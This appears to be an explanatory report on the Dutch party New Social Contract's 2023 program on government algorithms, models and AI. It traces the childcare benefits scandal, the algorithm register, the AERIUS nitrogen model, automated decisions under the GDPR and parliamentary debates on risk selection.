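# New Social Contract's 2023 program on digital government, algorithms and AI

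## The party, the benefits scandal and the main documents

New Social Contract (Nieuw Sociaal Contract, NSC) is a Dutch political party founded on 19 August 2023 by Pieter Omtzigt, a member of the House of Representatives who had broken with the Christian Democrats (CDA). It won 20 of the 150 seats in the House three months later, entered a coalition cabinet in July 2024, and lost all its seats in October 2025. NSC campaigned on repairing the way the Netherlands is governed. Much of its criticism concerned the models on which ministries base policy, the algorithms agencies use to select people for checks, and the personal data that feed them. This criticism grew out of a scandal over childcare benefits that Omtzigt had spent years helping to expose.

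In this debate, a model is a calculation that represents part of the world and that officials use to make policy or support decisions. The term covers estimates of how much nitrogen a farm deposits on a nature reserve and of the chance that a benefit application contains an error. An algorithm is a set of rules, written by people or learned from data, that a computer uses to turn input into a score, a selection or a decision. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person with little or no human judgment. Many government systems only determine whose file an official will open.

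### The benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim childcare benefit, which the tax authority pays in advance and settles afterwards. For years, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit when it found a mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. This left many families owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority also treated thousands of them as fraudsters, often without showing them the evidence, and then refused them a payment plan because of that label.

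The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose benefit the tax authority had stopped because it suspected their childcare agency. By 2025 the government's compensation office had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public, and its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

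Omtzigt sat in the House for the CDA, one of the governing parties, while he pressed the government for documents and answers. His closest ally was Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, and journalists, lawyers and the parents did much of the investigating. The news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Ledenvergadering NSC eindigt in chaos na aftreden bestuur* (2026), credits him with a key role in exposing the scandal and traces the founding of NSC indirectly to it.

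From 2013 the benefits office scored new applications with a risk classification model, which was trained on earlier applications to identify features associated with errors. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of those features was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and called this discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of Dutch citizens, about 1.4 million people in 2018, although it no longer had any lawful use for the records.

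The other system was a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"). Tax officials used it to list people they suspected of fraud, sometimes on little evidence, and the authority shared these suspicions with other public bodies. The list held more than 270,000 people, according to the regulator, and they generally did not know they were on it. People on the list could be denied a payment plan or a debt settlement. The authority took the system offline in February 2020.

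People often confuse the model with the blacklist. The model computed a likelihood, while the blacklist was used to store and share suspicions that people had typed in. Their victims overlapped only partly, since the blacklist held several times as many people as the compensation office has recognised as victims. The amount a parent had to repay depended on how the authority and the courts interpreted the law, not on the model.

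### From a book to an election program

Omtzigt published *Een nieuw sociaal contract* ("A new social contract") in February 2021, while he was still a CDA member, and left that party in June. His team summarised the book in *Politieke lijn Groep Omtzigt* (2023), one of the founding papers of his new party, Nieuw Sociaal Contract. Page 9 lists the book's ten proposals for repairing the state, which the team says were based on the experience of the benefits scandal. Most are constitutional or administrative, such as letting judges test laws against the constitution, electing MPs by region, putting legal protection and the archives in order, and making inspectorates independent. The ninth is to base fewer decisions on models that are not public and to set up more think tanks. The team warned that without these reforms another benefits scandal would happen somewhere else.

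In that paper, the complaints about models and blacklists are still separate. The passage on models (p. 12) is aimed at bodies such as the planning bureaus, the state institutes that calculate the effects of policy. Omtzigt objected that a good score in the model had become the goal instead of a good result in the real world. The fraud blacklist appears two pages later, in a discussion of how individuals can defend themselves against a state that knows more and more about them.

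On the same day, the party published a more philosophical statement of principles. Nieuw Sociaal Contract's *Grondgedachten & Uitgangspunten* (2023) put people and their relationships at the centre and promised a society in which nobody finds a letter on the doormat based on "invisible algorithms, statistical probability and blind collection rules" (p. 7). The party also wrote that AI offers great progress in health care, education and science but carries risks that make strong international regulation urgent, as the benefits scandal had painfully shown (p. 8). The term AI is defensible for the scandal's risk model, which did learn from data, but it fits the "secret blacklists" mentioned on the same page poorly, because officials filled those themselves.

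Nieuw Sociaal Contract published its election program, *Tijd voor herstel* ("Time for repair", 2023), in October, about eight weeks after the party's founding. Omtzigt conceded in the foreword that opening with government reform might sound strange when the country had so many urgent problems. He argued that the technocratic way of governing had caused these problems, so nobody could solve them while it lasted.

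In the introduction, on page 5, NSC describes a common pattern in the failures of recent years: parliament and other watchdogs received poor information, courts could not test laws against the constitution, and citizens lacked legal protection. It adds that algorithms with opaque data and assumptions "often played a dubious role", and the party's digital agenda rests on this claim.

NSC did not support this short sentence with figures. On page 9 the party named the cases it had in mind, writing that models had played a dubious part in the nitrogen crisis, the gas crisis, the benefits scandal and the coronavirus crisis. The paragraph uses "models" and "algorithms" as if they meant the same thing. That may be enough to express a general distrust of calculations that pass for objective. But an error in a nitrogen model changes a rule for everyone the rule covers, whereas an error in a risk score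 affects one family, which may never learn that it had a score. Opening up the model, as NSC asked, helps those two groups in different ways.

The account of the scandal on page 61 has a different emphasis from the others. Here Nieuw Sociaal Contract described a "blacklist" of alleged fraud signals and argued that families lost access to all sorts of services because agencies kept sharing and using the information unchecked. This account does not mention the risk model. None of these passages mentions nationality, the point the privacy regulator had criticized most severely. The program's version of the scandal is therefore selective, written to support a fair but limited case about secrecy and data sharing.

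The order of the program's thirteen chapters reflects the party's priorities. The first, "Good governance", contains the passage on models and a proposal to let citizens repair mistakes during a procedure. The government's own use of algorithms takes up only part of chapter 10, "Our digital environment" (pages 59 to 63), which also covers topics such as addictive smartphones, dependence on American cloud companies, and encryption that a quantum computer might break. Like the other chapters, it opens with what the party expects of government and society. Government must not build a "surveillance state", and citizens should pay more attention to one another and less to their phones.

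### What each document could bind

An election program is a political commitment without legal force. Nieuw Sociaal Contract described its program as an outline that it would have to work out with political and social partners, and expected the repairs to take longer than one parliamentary term (p. 5). With 20 of 150 seats, the party could not carry out any of the program alone.

NSC's partners were Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, the right-wing liberal VVD and the farmers' party BBB. On 16 May 2024, almost six months after the election, the four parties presented *Hoop, lef en trots* (2024) ("Hope, courage and pride"), an outline coalition agreement between their parliamentary groups for 2024 to 2028. NSC's influence is visible in the headline promises on page 2, which include two of its oldest demands, a constitutional court and a different electoral system, and in the seventh of the ten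 main points, "Good governance and a strong rule of law". The agreement has no separate heading for digital government.

The parties called the new team a "program cabinet" and instructed it to turn their outline into a government program (pp. 2–3). The result was the Schoof cabinet's *Regeerprogramma* (2024), dated 13 September. The ministers wrote it under Dick Schoof, a former senior civil servant without a party. They described their cabinet as extra-parliamentary, meaning that it was more distant from the coalition's MPs than Dutch cabinets usually are, and offered to look for solutions with the whole House (p. 9). Of the three documents, the government program is the first in which the people running the ministries set out what they meant to do. An annex lists the bills they expected to produce.

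None of the three documents is law. Creating a new right for citizens or a new duty for agencies required a bill passed by both chambers, or at least a funded ministerial decision. NSC had no seats in the Senate, because the provinces had elected that chamber in May 2023, before the party existed, and its three partners together had no majority there. A promise in the government program is therefore evidence of intention, and only later records can show whether it was carried out.

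Two more texts help to show which ideas lasted. The first is NSC's program for the 2025 election, and the second is the coalition agreement that D66, VVD and CDA reached without NSC after that election.

### Posts in the cabinet, and the party's decline

When the Schoof cabinet took office on 2 July 2024, NSC received several of the posts closest to its program. Judith Uitermark became minister of the Interior, with responsibility for the constitution and public administration. Eddy van Hijum, who had chaired the committee that wrote the 2023 program, became minister of Social Affairs and a deputy prime minister. Nora Achahbar became state secretary, or junior minister, for benefits at the Ministry of Finance, which gave NSC responsibility for compensating the scandal's victims. She resigned that November, and Sandra Palmen succeeded her, also for NSC. As a lawyer at the tax authority, Palmen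 had warned her superiors in 2017 that they were wronging parents.

NSC had written more about government algorithms than any other party, but it did not hold the post that dealt with them day to day. Zsolt Szabó of the PVV became state secretary for digitalisation, and his portfolio included the algorithm register, the public website on which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. He worked in the ministry led by Uitermark, an NSC minister. When the PVV left the cabinet, the portfolio passed to Eddie van Marum of BBB.

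NSC had little time in any case, since its ministers were in office for less than fourteen months. During the 2023 campaign Omtzigt had ruled out governing with the PVV, saying it did not meet the basic conditions of the rule of law. Support for NSC collapsed soon after he joined Wilders in a coalition, as Darroch (2026) recounts in *Two NSC MPs join exodus as Keijzer triggers conference walkout*. Omtzigt gave up the leadership and left parliament in April 2025, citing the toll on his health and family life. The PVV withdrew from the coalition on 3 June over asylum policy, and Wilders blamed NSC for obstruction. NSC's ministers stayed on as caretakers until 22 August, when they walked out after a dispute over measures against Israel. The blog post *Suïcidaal NSC* (Kroeger, 2026) mocks them for leaving a cabinet that had already fallen.

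In the election of 29 October 2025, the party received 39,408 votes (0.37 percent), down from 1.34 million (almost 13 percent) two years earlier. Many of its voters returned to the CDA, according to Darroch. Van Hijum, by then the leader, stepped down in January 2026, and nobody replaced him. The party had about 2,000 members at the start of that year.

The party's last elected politician, the member of the European Parliament Dirk Gotink, left the party in October 2026, as Darroch (2026) reported in *NSC loses last seat in parliament as MEP Dirk Gotink quits party*. He kept his seat. He objected to the board's invitation to Mona Keijzer, a former BBB deputy prime minister who was building her own conservative movement. Keijzer spoke at the members' meeting in Breda on 10 October and claimed common ground with Omtzigt, who in her view had also opposed the "model reality" on which The Hague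 bases its decisions, as ANP reported in Dagblad010's *Keijzer op bezoek bij NSC* (2026). About half the delegates left the room when she took the stage.

The acting chairman, Ronald de Bruin, insisted that cooperation with Keijzer was not under consideration. He also told the meeting that NSC would not stand in the 2027 provincial elections because it lacked support in the provinces, according to Nieuws.nl's *NSC doet niet mee aan provinciale verkiezingen* (2026). Since provincial councillors elect the Senate, the party loses its next chance to enter parliament. When the board then refused on procedural grounds to allow a vote of no confidence, several members compared the refusal to the strict application of rules that had crushed parents in the benefits scandal, ANP reported in Dagblad010. The whole board resigned the same day.

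## Making government models and algorithms public

NSC wanted the government to publish both policy models and case algorithms, which agencies apply to the data of one person or company. Official Dutch usage does not clearly separate the two. The definition of an algorithm that members of the House heard in the *Technische briefing commissie Digitalisering* (2025) is broad enough to cover any policy model that runs on a computer. Some systems also serve both purposes, such as the nitrogen model AERIUS, which informs national policy and helps decide whether a farmer gets a permit.

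### The argument on page 9

On page 9 of its 2023 program, Nieuw Sociaal Contract argued that officials increasingly use algorithms as a "so-called objective" way of making decisions. But the results depend on human choices, it said, because people program models with assumptions and train them on data. The party therefore wanted the state to be open about the data and assumptions behind any model it uses to make decisions or policy. It also promised a scientific standard for when the government may use models for policy.

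The conclusion about openness also depends on a premise NSC left unstated, that whoever makes such choices for the state must answer for them to parliament and the public. Few people would dispute that. NSC needed the standard to address a separate issue, whether a model is fit for its purpose. Publication doesn't settle this, because a model that outsiders can inspect may still be the wrong tool for the question, while a secret model may be accurate. NSC limited the standard to policy, and page 9 contains no rule on when an agency may score individual applicants.

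Researchers largely agree that models are not neutral. In June 2025 a panel of experts discussed decision-making with models at a conference in Leiden. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Verslag van uitkomsten van het Data for Policy-panel* (2025), the panel stressed that even models with a strong scientific basis contain values and choices that their users often do not notice. In climate and energy models, for example, technical and economic assumptions dominate, and questions of fairness and of who bears the costs are overlooked. The panel therefore wanted openness about choices and values as well as code and datasets. It also warned that politicians like to base decisions on a single figure, such as the reproduction number of a virus, and then neglect non-numerical knowledge.

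According to a text in a file on guidelines for models, which Provincie Zuid-Holland released under the open-government act, official norms often rest on models, so an authority that imposes such a norm also imposes the model's simplifications. The political choices in the model then bind people, although in most cases nobody made those choices through a democratic process.

The law already required this openness for one model, AERIUS. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, ruled on nitrogen permits that relied on it. The court required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative, because people could not otherwise contest the decisions. NSC's program would in effect extend this rule to every model the government uses.

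The scientific standard would have been new. It suited a party that objected to managers rather than scientists. On page 7, NSC complained that process managers, lawyers and bookkeepers had come to determine policy in place of people who know the subject. But science can only partly settle whether a model is good enough for a given use. Scientists can estimate the model's error, but how much error is acceptable and who should bear the consequences are political questions. The Leiden panel had the same difficulty when it discussed which models need the strictest openness. It found that the line between a routine tool, such as a simple decision tree, and a politically sensitive model depends on the context, so somebody has to judge each case.

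### Evasion and complexity

Agencies that keep a case algorithm secret usually argue that publication would help people evade checks. The Dutch state made this argument in court when it refused to disclose the risk model and indicators of SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to identify people for fraud investigations. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court reasoned that without the model and indicators, nobody could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

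On page 62 of its program, NSC demanded that the public register of algorithms make no exception for those used in enforcement. The Dutch word for enforcement, *handhaving*, covers checks on taxes, permits and benefits as well as police work, so a general exemption could have hidden systems like the risk model in the benefits scandal.

The party did not discuss evasion, however. The objection has some force, but much depends on what an agency publishes. Applicants cannot change their nationality to avoid a check, so nobody could have cheated by learning that the benefits office's model used it, and disclosure might have ended the discrimination years earlier. But if an agency published the exact number of childcare hours above which it inspects a claim, people could stay just below it. An agency can disclose the types of data, the legal basis and the results of bias tests while keeping such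 thresholds secret. NSC could have made this distinction without giving up its demand, since a register entry does not have to contain every parameter.

Complexity is harder to deal with, because a model that has learned from data may combine hundreds of features in ways its own developers cannot explain. The Leiden panel called transparency necessary but insufficient for such systems. Publishing everything does little to help people who have to understand a decision or want to contest it. The panel recommended giving them understandable reasons, involving them in building models and adding procedural safeguards.

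It also pointed out that different readers need different information. Engineers can use the code and auditors can use the error rates, but citizens often lack the knowledge and means to use either. Someone whose application was rejected mainly needs the reason for that decision, and the right to receive it is a separate one. NSC's proposal for a technology bureau to support the House (p. 61) would at least have given parliament some staff who could read what ministries published.

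### The algorithm register

The government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies use it to describe in plain language what an algorithm is for, which data it uses and on what legal basis, how it works, and officials' role in the decision. They do not have to publish the code. The register groups entries into high-risk AI systems (category A), algorithms with a significant impact on people (category B) and other algorithms.

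Ten months later NSC complained that many entries in the algorithm register contained no useful information on how the algorithms worked (p. 62). The party wanted officials to fill in the existing register properly. It also supported the outgoing government's digital work agenda and called for strict legislation on algorithms and AI.

The transparency group Open State estimated in December 2024 that public bodies had registered only 2 percent of the government algorithms with a significant impact. The ministries together had supplied 4 percent of the entries. In *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), Open State therefore called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unachievable. The 2 percent is a rough figure because nobody knows the true number of algorithms, but the Netherlands Court of Audit got a similar result by counting AI systems. In 2024 it asked 70 central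 government organisations which AI systems they had, and 5 percent of the 433 they reported were in the register.

The Court of Audit's work also helps explain why entries can contain so little information. According to Open State's *Whitepaper 5 sterren model* (2024), more than a third of the participating organisations did not know whether their system worked properly, and agencies without test results have none to publish. The same white paper cites a 2023 survey in which half of the population thought agencies were not honest and transparent about their use of algorithms.

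Ministries now report on the register every year, but they mainly give a count of their entries. Ministerie van VWS (2024), the health ministry, announced that from the following year the government's annual report on its operations would cover its progress in filling the register. In a later letter, the ministry reported that it had entries for algorithms with a significant impact and used no high-risk algorithms. Such reports show whether a ministry is taking part, but a ministry could still do well on the count with the kind of empty entries that NSC had criticised.

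Under Dutch law, registering algorithms was voluntary for public bodies in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies that use high-risk AI systems to register them in a European database. Systems that assess claims for essential benefits go in the public section, while those for law enforcement, migration and border control go in a section that only the authorities can see. This is a narrower version of the exemption NSC opposed. The Act also leaves out simple rule-based algorithms, which can harm people just as much but do not count as AI.

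### From a standard to a menu

In the coalition agreement of May 2024, NSC secured more on this subject than it had asked for in its program. PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB promised a scientific standard for the use of models and algorithms, so the standard now covered individual cases as well as policy (p. 19). Models and algorithms had to be "public and traceable", so that an outsider could follow how the result came about. The parties also introduced a package insert, like the leaflet in a box of medicine, to inform users what a model or algorithm is and isn't for.

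In 2023 NSC wanted the standard to determine when the government may not use a model. The agreement moved the part about unsuitable uses to the insert, which could warn against a use but not prohibit it. Any prohibition now depended on what the standard would say.

Four months later the Schoof cabinet separated the two kinds of calculation again (p. 89 of the government program). For algorithms, it promised stronger supervision and legislation to improve transparency and legal protection. For models in the policy process, it would only "promote" openness and transparency, with an insert on their limits and proper uses. The passage does not mention the scientific standard. In the chapter on agriculture, the cabinet did say more generally that calculations and calculation methods need regular testing against reality, in the Netherlands and in Europe (p. 47). That is close to what a scientific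 standard would require, but the cabinet did not say who would do the testing and attached no consequences to a bad result.

Omtzigt then reminded the cabinet of its coalition's agreement in a parliamentary motion with his NSC colleague Jesse Six Dijkstra, *Motie van de leden Omtzigt en Six Dijkstra* (2025). They noted that government action often rests on abstract and sometimes secret models, and asked the government to explain before April how it would compile the standard, make it enforceable and draw up the insert.

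State secretary Szabó replied on 9 May in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), dividing the task into two questions. The first was which theoretical frameworks and instruments exist for validating models and making them transparent. He described the answer as a "menu" from which public bodies could choose. Leiden University's institute of public administration would investigate this question and report in the last quarter of 2025. The second, which went to the expert panel in June, was how officials should choose a model and whether a framework for weighing the options existed.

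A menu gives public bodies several acceptable methods to choose from. This is weaker than the kind of standard NSC had in mind in 2023, which would rule out some uses. Szabó did ask the researchers to consider enforceability, so a stricter outcome remained possible. The panel wanted the insert to go beyond technical details and make clear the limits of the knowledge a model provides.

Szabó promised to report to the House at the end of 2025 on the "elaboration and progress" of the standard and the insert. NSC's ministers left the cabinet in August, before the Leiden study was due. The standard the party had negotiated was therefore not finished during its time in government, and it remains unclear whether it was finished later.

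### The nitrogen model AERIUS

A standard might have made a difference for AERIUS, the model used to estimate nitrogen pollution from Dutch building projects. Farms, traffic and industry emit ammonia and nitrogen oxides, which settle on nature reserves and allow grasses and nettles to crowd out rarer plants. Anyone who wants to build a barn or a road near a protected area may therefore need a nature permit. The applicant enters the expected emissions in AERIUS Calculator, which estimates how the nitrogen will spread through the air and how many mol will land on each hectare of vulnerable nature per year. One mol of nitrogen weighs 14 grams.

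The model largely meets NSC's demand for openness. Anyone can run the calculator online, and its developers publish the code and documentation. People have been able to examine its assumptions for years, and the main dispute is about what the government uses it for.

An expert committee chaired by the environmental scientist Leen Hordijk reviewed the Dutch nitrogen calculations in 2020. It considered the science good enough to calculate deposition nationwide, but judged AERIUS Calculator unfit for its role in permits. The software gave results for individual hectares in more detail than the calculations could support. It also treated sources unequally, counting nitrogen from road traffic only up to five kilometres away and nitrogen from farms over much longer distances. The government later introduced a limit of 25 kilometres for all sources. This removed the inequality, but the results for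 single hectares were still too precise.

A package insert based on the committee's findings would recommend the nitrogen model for estimating national deposition, comparing policies and following trends, but warn against relying on it to calculate how much one barn adds to a particular hectare. Under the standard NSC proposed in 2023, officials might have had to stop using it for that calculation. But European nature law allows a permit only when the authorities are certain that a project will not damage a protected site, and they could hardly ever be certain without any calculation.

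The coalition parties agreed to replace the calculator used for permits as soon as there was a legally tenable alternative and, where models were unavoidable, to base them partly on field measurements and observations (p. 12). This is consistent with the committee's findings. The cabinet promised only to investigate how to replace the calculator (p. 53).

The agreement's minimum threshold is harder to reconcile with its demand for science. The four parties wanted a "scientifically sound" lower limit or threshold of at least 1 mol per hectare per year (p. 13). Projects below it would no longer need a nitrogen permit.

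Some lower limit makes sense, because permits could depend on a hundredth of a mol, about a seventh of a gram per hectare per year, and no field instrument can detect that amount from a single barn. Scientists might well conclude that a single source's calculated contribution is unreliable below 1 mol. But the parties set the minimum before anyone had established this, and their text would have ruled out a limit of 0.1 mol even if research had supported it.

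The 1 mol figure had also been used in a national nitrogen program that ran until 2019, under which many farmers whose projects would add no more than that amount only had to notify the authorities. The Council of State struck down the program in May 2019, leaving farmers who had relied on it without a valid permit. PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB wanted to use the new limit to legalise these farms with priority. The figure could still be correct, but it is a poor example of letting science decide because it matched the result the parties wanted.

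The parties also combined two different ideas in the phrase "lower limit or threshold". A lower limit for calculations is the point below which a model's results stop being meaningful, while a threshold for permits is the amount of extra nitrogen the government will accept, which depends on the state of the nature reserve and the number of projects. If a hundred farms each add 0.9 mol a year to the same hectare, it receives an extra 90 mol a year, or more than a kilogram of nitrogen, which could be harmful even if the model can't reliably calculate each farm's contribution.

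In the government program, the cabinet kept the idea of a "legally tenable" lower limit but called it a complex process (pp. 53–54). It no longer mentioned the figure of 1 mol or the requirement that the limit be scientifically sound.

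## Automated decisions, human contact and the right to correct mistakes

On page 62 of its 2023 program, Nieuw Sociaal Contract warned that algorithms and automatic assessments can lead to serious errors that nobody can repair. The party wrote that "a person is more than their data" and that algorithms make automated errors. It concluded that the government must guarantee openness about digital systems and decision rules in public services. Openness helps outsiders find errors, but it does not undo the harm to a family that has already lost its home because of one. On that page, the party did not propose a right to have a person make the decision or a way to get a wrong decision changed.

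NSC did propose remedies of this kind in other chapters, but did not connect them to algorithms. It wanted every government service to remain reachable by non-digital means, mainly for older and vulnerable people who suffer from "digi-stress" (p. 60). It also wanted a "citizen's loop", a chance to correct a mistake or report special circumstances at every stage of a procedure (p. 9).

The phrase "automated errors" reflects a real difference in scale. An official who misreads a rule harms the people whose cases they handle, while a computer program with the same misreading applies it to everyone. An agency can also correct a programming error for everyone at once, if it has kept good records. Errors usually become irreparable because of their consequences, such as years of debt or an eviction.

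### Scores, selections and decisions

The Dutch tax authority processes about ten million income tax returns automatically. A decision is fully automated when the computer accepts a return and issues the assessment without an official looking at it. The computer also sets aside returns that meet certain criteria. For example, people who claim mortgage interest for the first time get a letter with questions, because many of them make mistakes. This selection determines only who has to answer questions, not how much tax they owe. If an official then corrects the return, a person has made the decision, although the official might never have opened the file without the computer's selection.

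A rule that prohibits only fully automated decisions might not have stopped the risk model in the benefits scandal, because officials made the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, explicit consent or a law can justify an exception, with safeguards for the person concerned. The Dutch implementing act lets agencies automate decisions they need to take for a public task, unless they are based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict someone's characteristics or behaviour. A computer may therefore calculate a standard tax assessment, but a system that predicts who is likely to commit fraud raises harder legal questions.

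Agencies used to assume that article 22 did not cover a risk score as long as an official made the final decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on that assumption in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

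### The April 2024 debate

NSC's Jesse Six Dijkstra raised the ruling in a House committee on 17 April 2024, a month before the coalition agreement. According to the official record, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024), he told the outgoing government that the state advocate, the law firm that represents the Dutch state, had drawn from it the far-reaching conclusion that opaque risk profiles not based on a specific law were very probably illegal. Six Dijkstra asked whether the government agreed, how many departments used such profiles, and when the House would get the list of possibly unlawful algorithms that his colleague Folkert Idsinga had requested.

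Six Dijkstra wanted to keep risk selection. He said officials cannot detect all fraud by hand, so parliament should provide a firm legal basis for the algorithms it considers acceptable. He also suggested that the government submit new algorithms with a large impact on citizens to parliament before using them. Hanneke van der Werf of the liberal party D66 objected that this would expose the algorithms to political pressure, which had been part of the problem with childcare benefits. She had a point, since parliament itself had pushed for a hard line on fraud. Six Dijkstra replied that the House would need to debate only the algorithms it considered critical.

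Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for digitalisation, rejected prior submission to parliament as duplicative because the AI Act already required tests and supervision. She considered the existing rules sufficient but wanted more time to study the SCHUFA ruling. She had no overview of automated decision-making across the government and promised a letter before the summer explaining how she would respond to Idsinga's request.

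Marnix van Rij, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, said that, according to the state advocate, selecting a tax return for a check was probably a decision under the GDPR, and probably remained one when an official handled the file afterwards. In the extreme case, the tax authority would then have to draw random samples instead of targeting its checks. Van Rij had asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority for its opinion and was preparing a law on data processing by the tax, benefits and customs services.

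The regulator's advice, which the House received that autumn, was less drastic. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025) records Six Dijkstra's summary of it in a second debate in January 2025: the government may use algorithms for risk selection if it takes suitable precautions. It must use sound statistical methods, minimise and correct errors, and store data in a way that prevents discrimination. Citizens must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

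The government decided against making a separate inventory because risk selection was not automatically illegal. Six Dijkstra replied that the remaining algorithms were not automatically legal either, and asked for an overview of those that failed the regulator's conditions. His example was Preselect Recidive, which the public prosecution service uses to estimate whether a young suspect will reoffend. He called it highly error-prone and complained that the young suspects did not know it existed, although it could help determine whether they got a criminal record.

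He was also preparing his own bill to require a qualitative and a quantitative test for every risk-profiling algorithm. But he doubted that new legislation would achieve much while agencies ignored existing law. In his view, the GDPR already required them to tell people when an algorithm had played a part in a decision, and they hardly ever did.

### What a human reviewer can repair

In the same debate, Doğukan Ergin of the party DENK asked what "meaningful human intervention" meant, because he had found no definition in any law or guideline. Six Dijkstra answered that an algorithm must not have clear legal consequences for someone unless a person has looked at the case. Much depends on what that person can do, as an invented example shows.

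Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit applications, of which 1 percent are wrong. Its model flags 80 percent of the wrong applications and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong applications | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct applications | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,750 people the model flags, 4,950 (86 percent) did nothing wrong. Because correct applications far outnumber wrong ones, even a small error rate among the correct ones produces thousands of false alarms. The model is still useful, since officials who checked 5,750 applications at random would find only about 58 wrong ones, instead of 800. A flag is therefore a reason to check the application, but poor evidence that the applicant did something wrong. Six Dijkstra made a similar point when he accepted statistical predictions about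 groups but doubted that an algorithm could capture an individual's future behaviour.

A good reviewer can clear all 4,950 of these people before the agency decides, but needs the full file, enough time and the authority to ignore the score. Reviewers who know that the computer flagged an application as risky may read it with suspicion. If they wrongly reject one in ten of the correct applications, 495 people lose money they are entitled to, and the agency can still say that a human made every decision.

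Even perfect reviewers cannot find the 200 wrong applications that the model missed, because those applications never reach them. They also cannot undo the selection itself, so innocent people who are selected still have to find old invoices and perhaps wait months for their money.

Reviewers are also badly placed to notice discrimination. Suppose that 9,900 of the 99,000 correct applications come from foreign nationals, and that the model flags 20 percent of these but only 3.3 percent of the others. It still flags 4,950 correct applications. The reviewers may judge every file fairly, yet honest foreigners face a check six times as often as honest Dutch applicants. Someone has to compare the groups to discover this, which is why the regulator's demand for sound statistics matters as much as its demand for human involvement. The extra checks on foreigners will also turn up extra errors among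 them, and if the agency trains its next model on the errors its officials find, the bias may grow.

### Keeping a person within reach

The 2023 program would have kept non-digital contact for every government service. In the coalition agreement, PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB promised to maintain "existing" non-digital communication (p. 19), which may exclude services that had already moved entirely online. In other respects the four parties went further than NSC had, promising more places and longer hours for meeting officials in person, quicker and better telephone contact, and more help for people using digital services.

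The Schoof cabinet repeated in September 2024 that citizens should be able to reach the government at a desk, by telephone, in writing and online (pp. 87–88). It planned more public service desks in government buildings around the country, and wanted officials at any desk to find the answer to a question, whichever agency was responsible. It promised only to consider whether there was a need for a legal right to direct contact, which would have let citizens insist on all this.

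Access to an official helps little if that official knows nothing about the case. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the April 2024 debate, Barbara Kathmann of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA described this problem from experience. She had once received a demand for repayment and had gone from desk to desk asking officials which process they were part of. She argued that when an algorithm selects someone for a fraud check, the letter to that person should say so and identify the algorithm and a contact person. Van Huffelen called this a fair request and promised to look at it when revising the General Administrative Law Act, which sets out how public bodies take decisions and how citizens contest them.

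Naming an official on letters would cost little and give people a way to report a mistake before it became a legal dispute. But the coalition parties left it out of their paragraph on contact with citizens, and the cabinet did not add it to its own.

### The citizen's loop and the right to make a mistake

Dutch administrative courts can already let an agency repair a defect in its decision during a case, which lawyers call the administrative loop. The citizen's loop would give citizens a similar chance. For example, someone who forgot to submit a childcare contract could still do so and would not lose the case over it.

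NSC wanted this chance at every stage, including before a case goes to court. That matters because many people never object to a decision, or miss the six-week deadline. The coalition parties did not mention the loop in their chapter on good governance, but the Schoof cabinet planned to include it in a bill amending the General Administrative Law Act (p. 88). The cabinet described it as a way to strengthen citizens' position before the administrative court, which is narrower than NSC's proposal and would come too late for people who give up earlier. The same bill was meant to encourage agencies to make personal contact and work more informally, which could keep some cases from reaching a judge.

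In their coalition agreement, PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB stated without qualification that citizens would have a right to make a mistake and that a single error could no longer push them into serious trouble (p. 19). They also promised to sharply cut the government's charges for reminders and debt collection.

Four months later the cabinet said this idea was partly behind the amendment of the General Administrative Law Act, and promised to consider whether it could and should soon introduce a uniform right for all areas of government (p. 88). It had a more definite plan for social security, a bill on enforcement that would give agencies several ways to respond to a violation (p. 89). A 2013 law had at first required agencies to fine people the full amount they had wrongly received, even when they had only forgotten to report something. The bill would let officials treat an oversight differently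 from deliberate fraud. NSC's Eddy van Hijum, the minister of Social Affairs, was responsible for the bill.

Lower fines would not have been enough for the parents in the benefits scandal, because they mostly owed repayments. A right to make a mistake would have protected them only if it had also limited the repayment to the amount they had wrongly received.

### The July 2025 letter

Van Huffelen had hoped to finish a public consultation on algorithms and the General Administrative Law Act in the spring of 2024. The consultation drew sixteen responses. The House received the results on 11 July 2025, after the PVV had left the coalition, in the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie's *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025).

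A group of legal scholars led by Anne Meuwese had submitted the most concrete proposal. Agencies already have to give reasons for their decisions. The scholars wanted agencies that had used an algorithm to also have to explain in plain language which data and decision rules they used. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom proposed something similar. The association of municipalities asked for clear limits, so that agencies and judges would not have to work out what general principles meant. The Council for the Judiciary wondered whether administrative courts might need a specialised investigating judge for AI.

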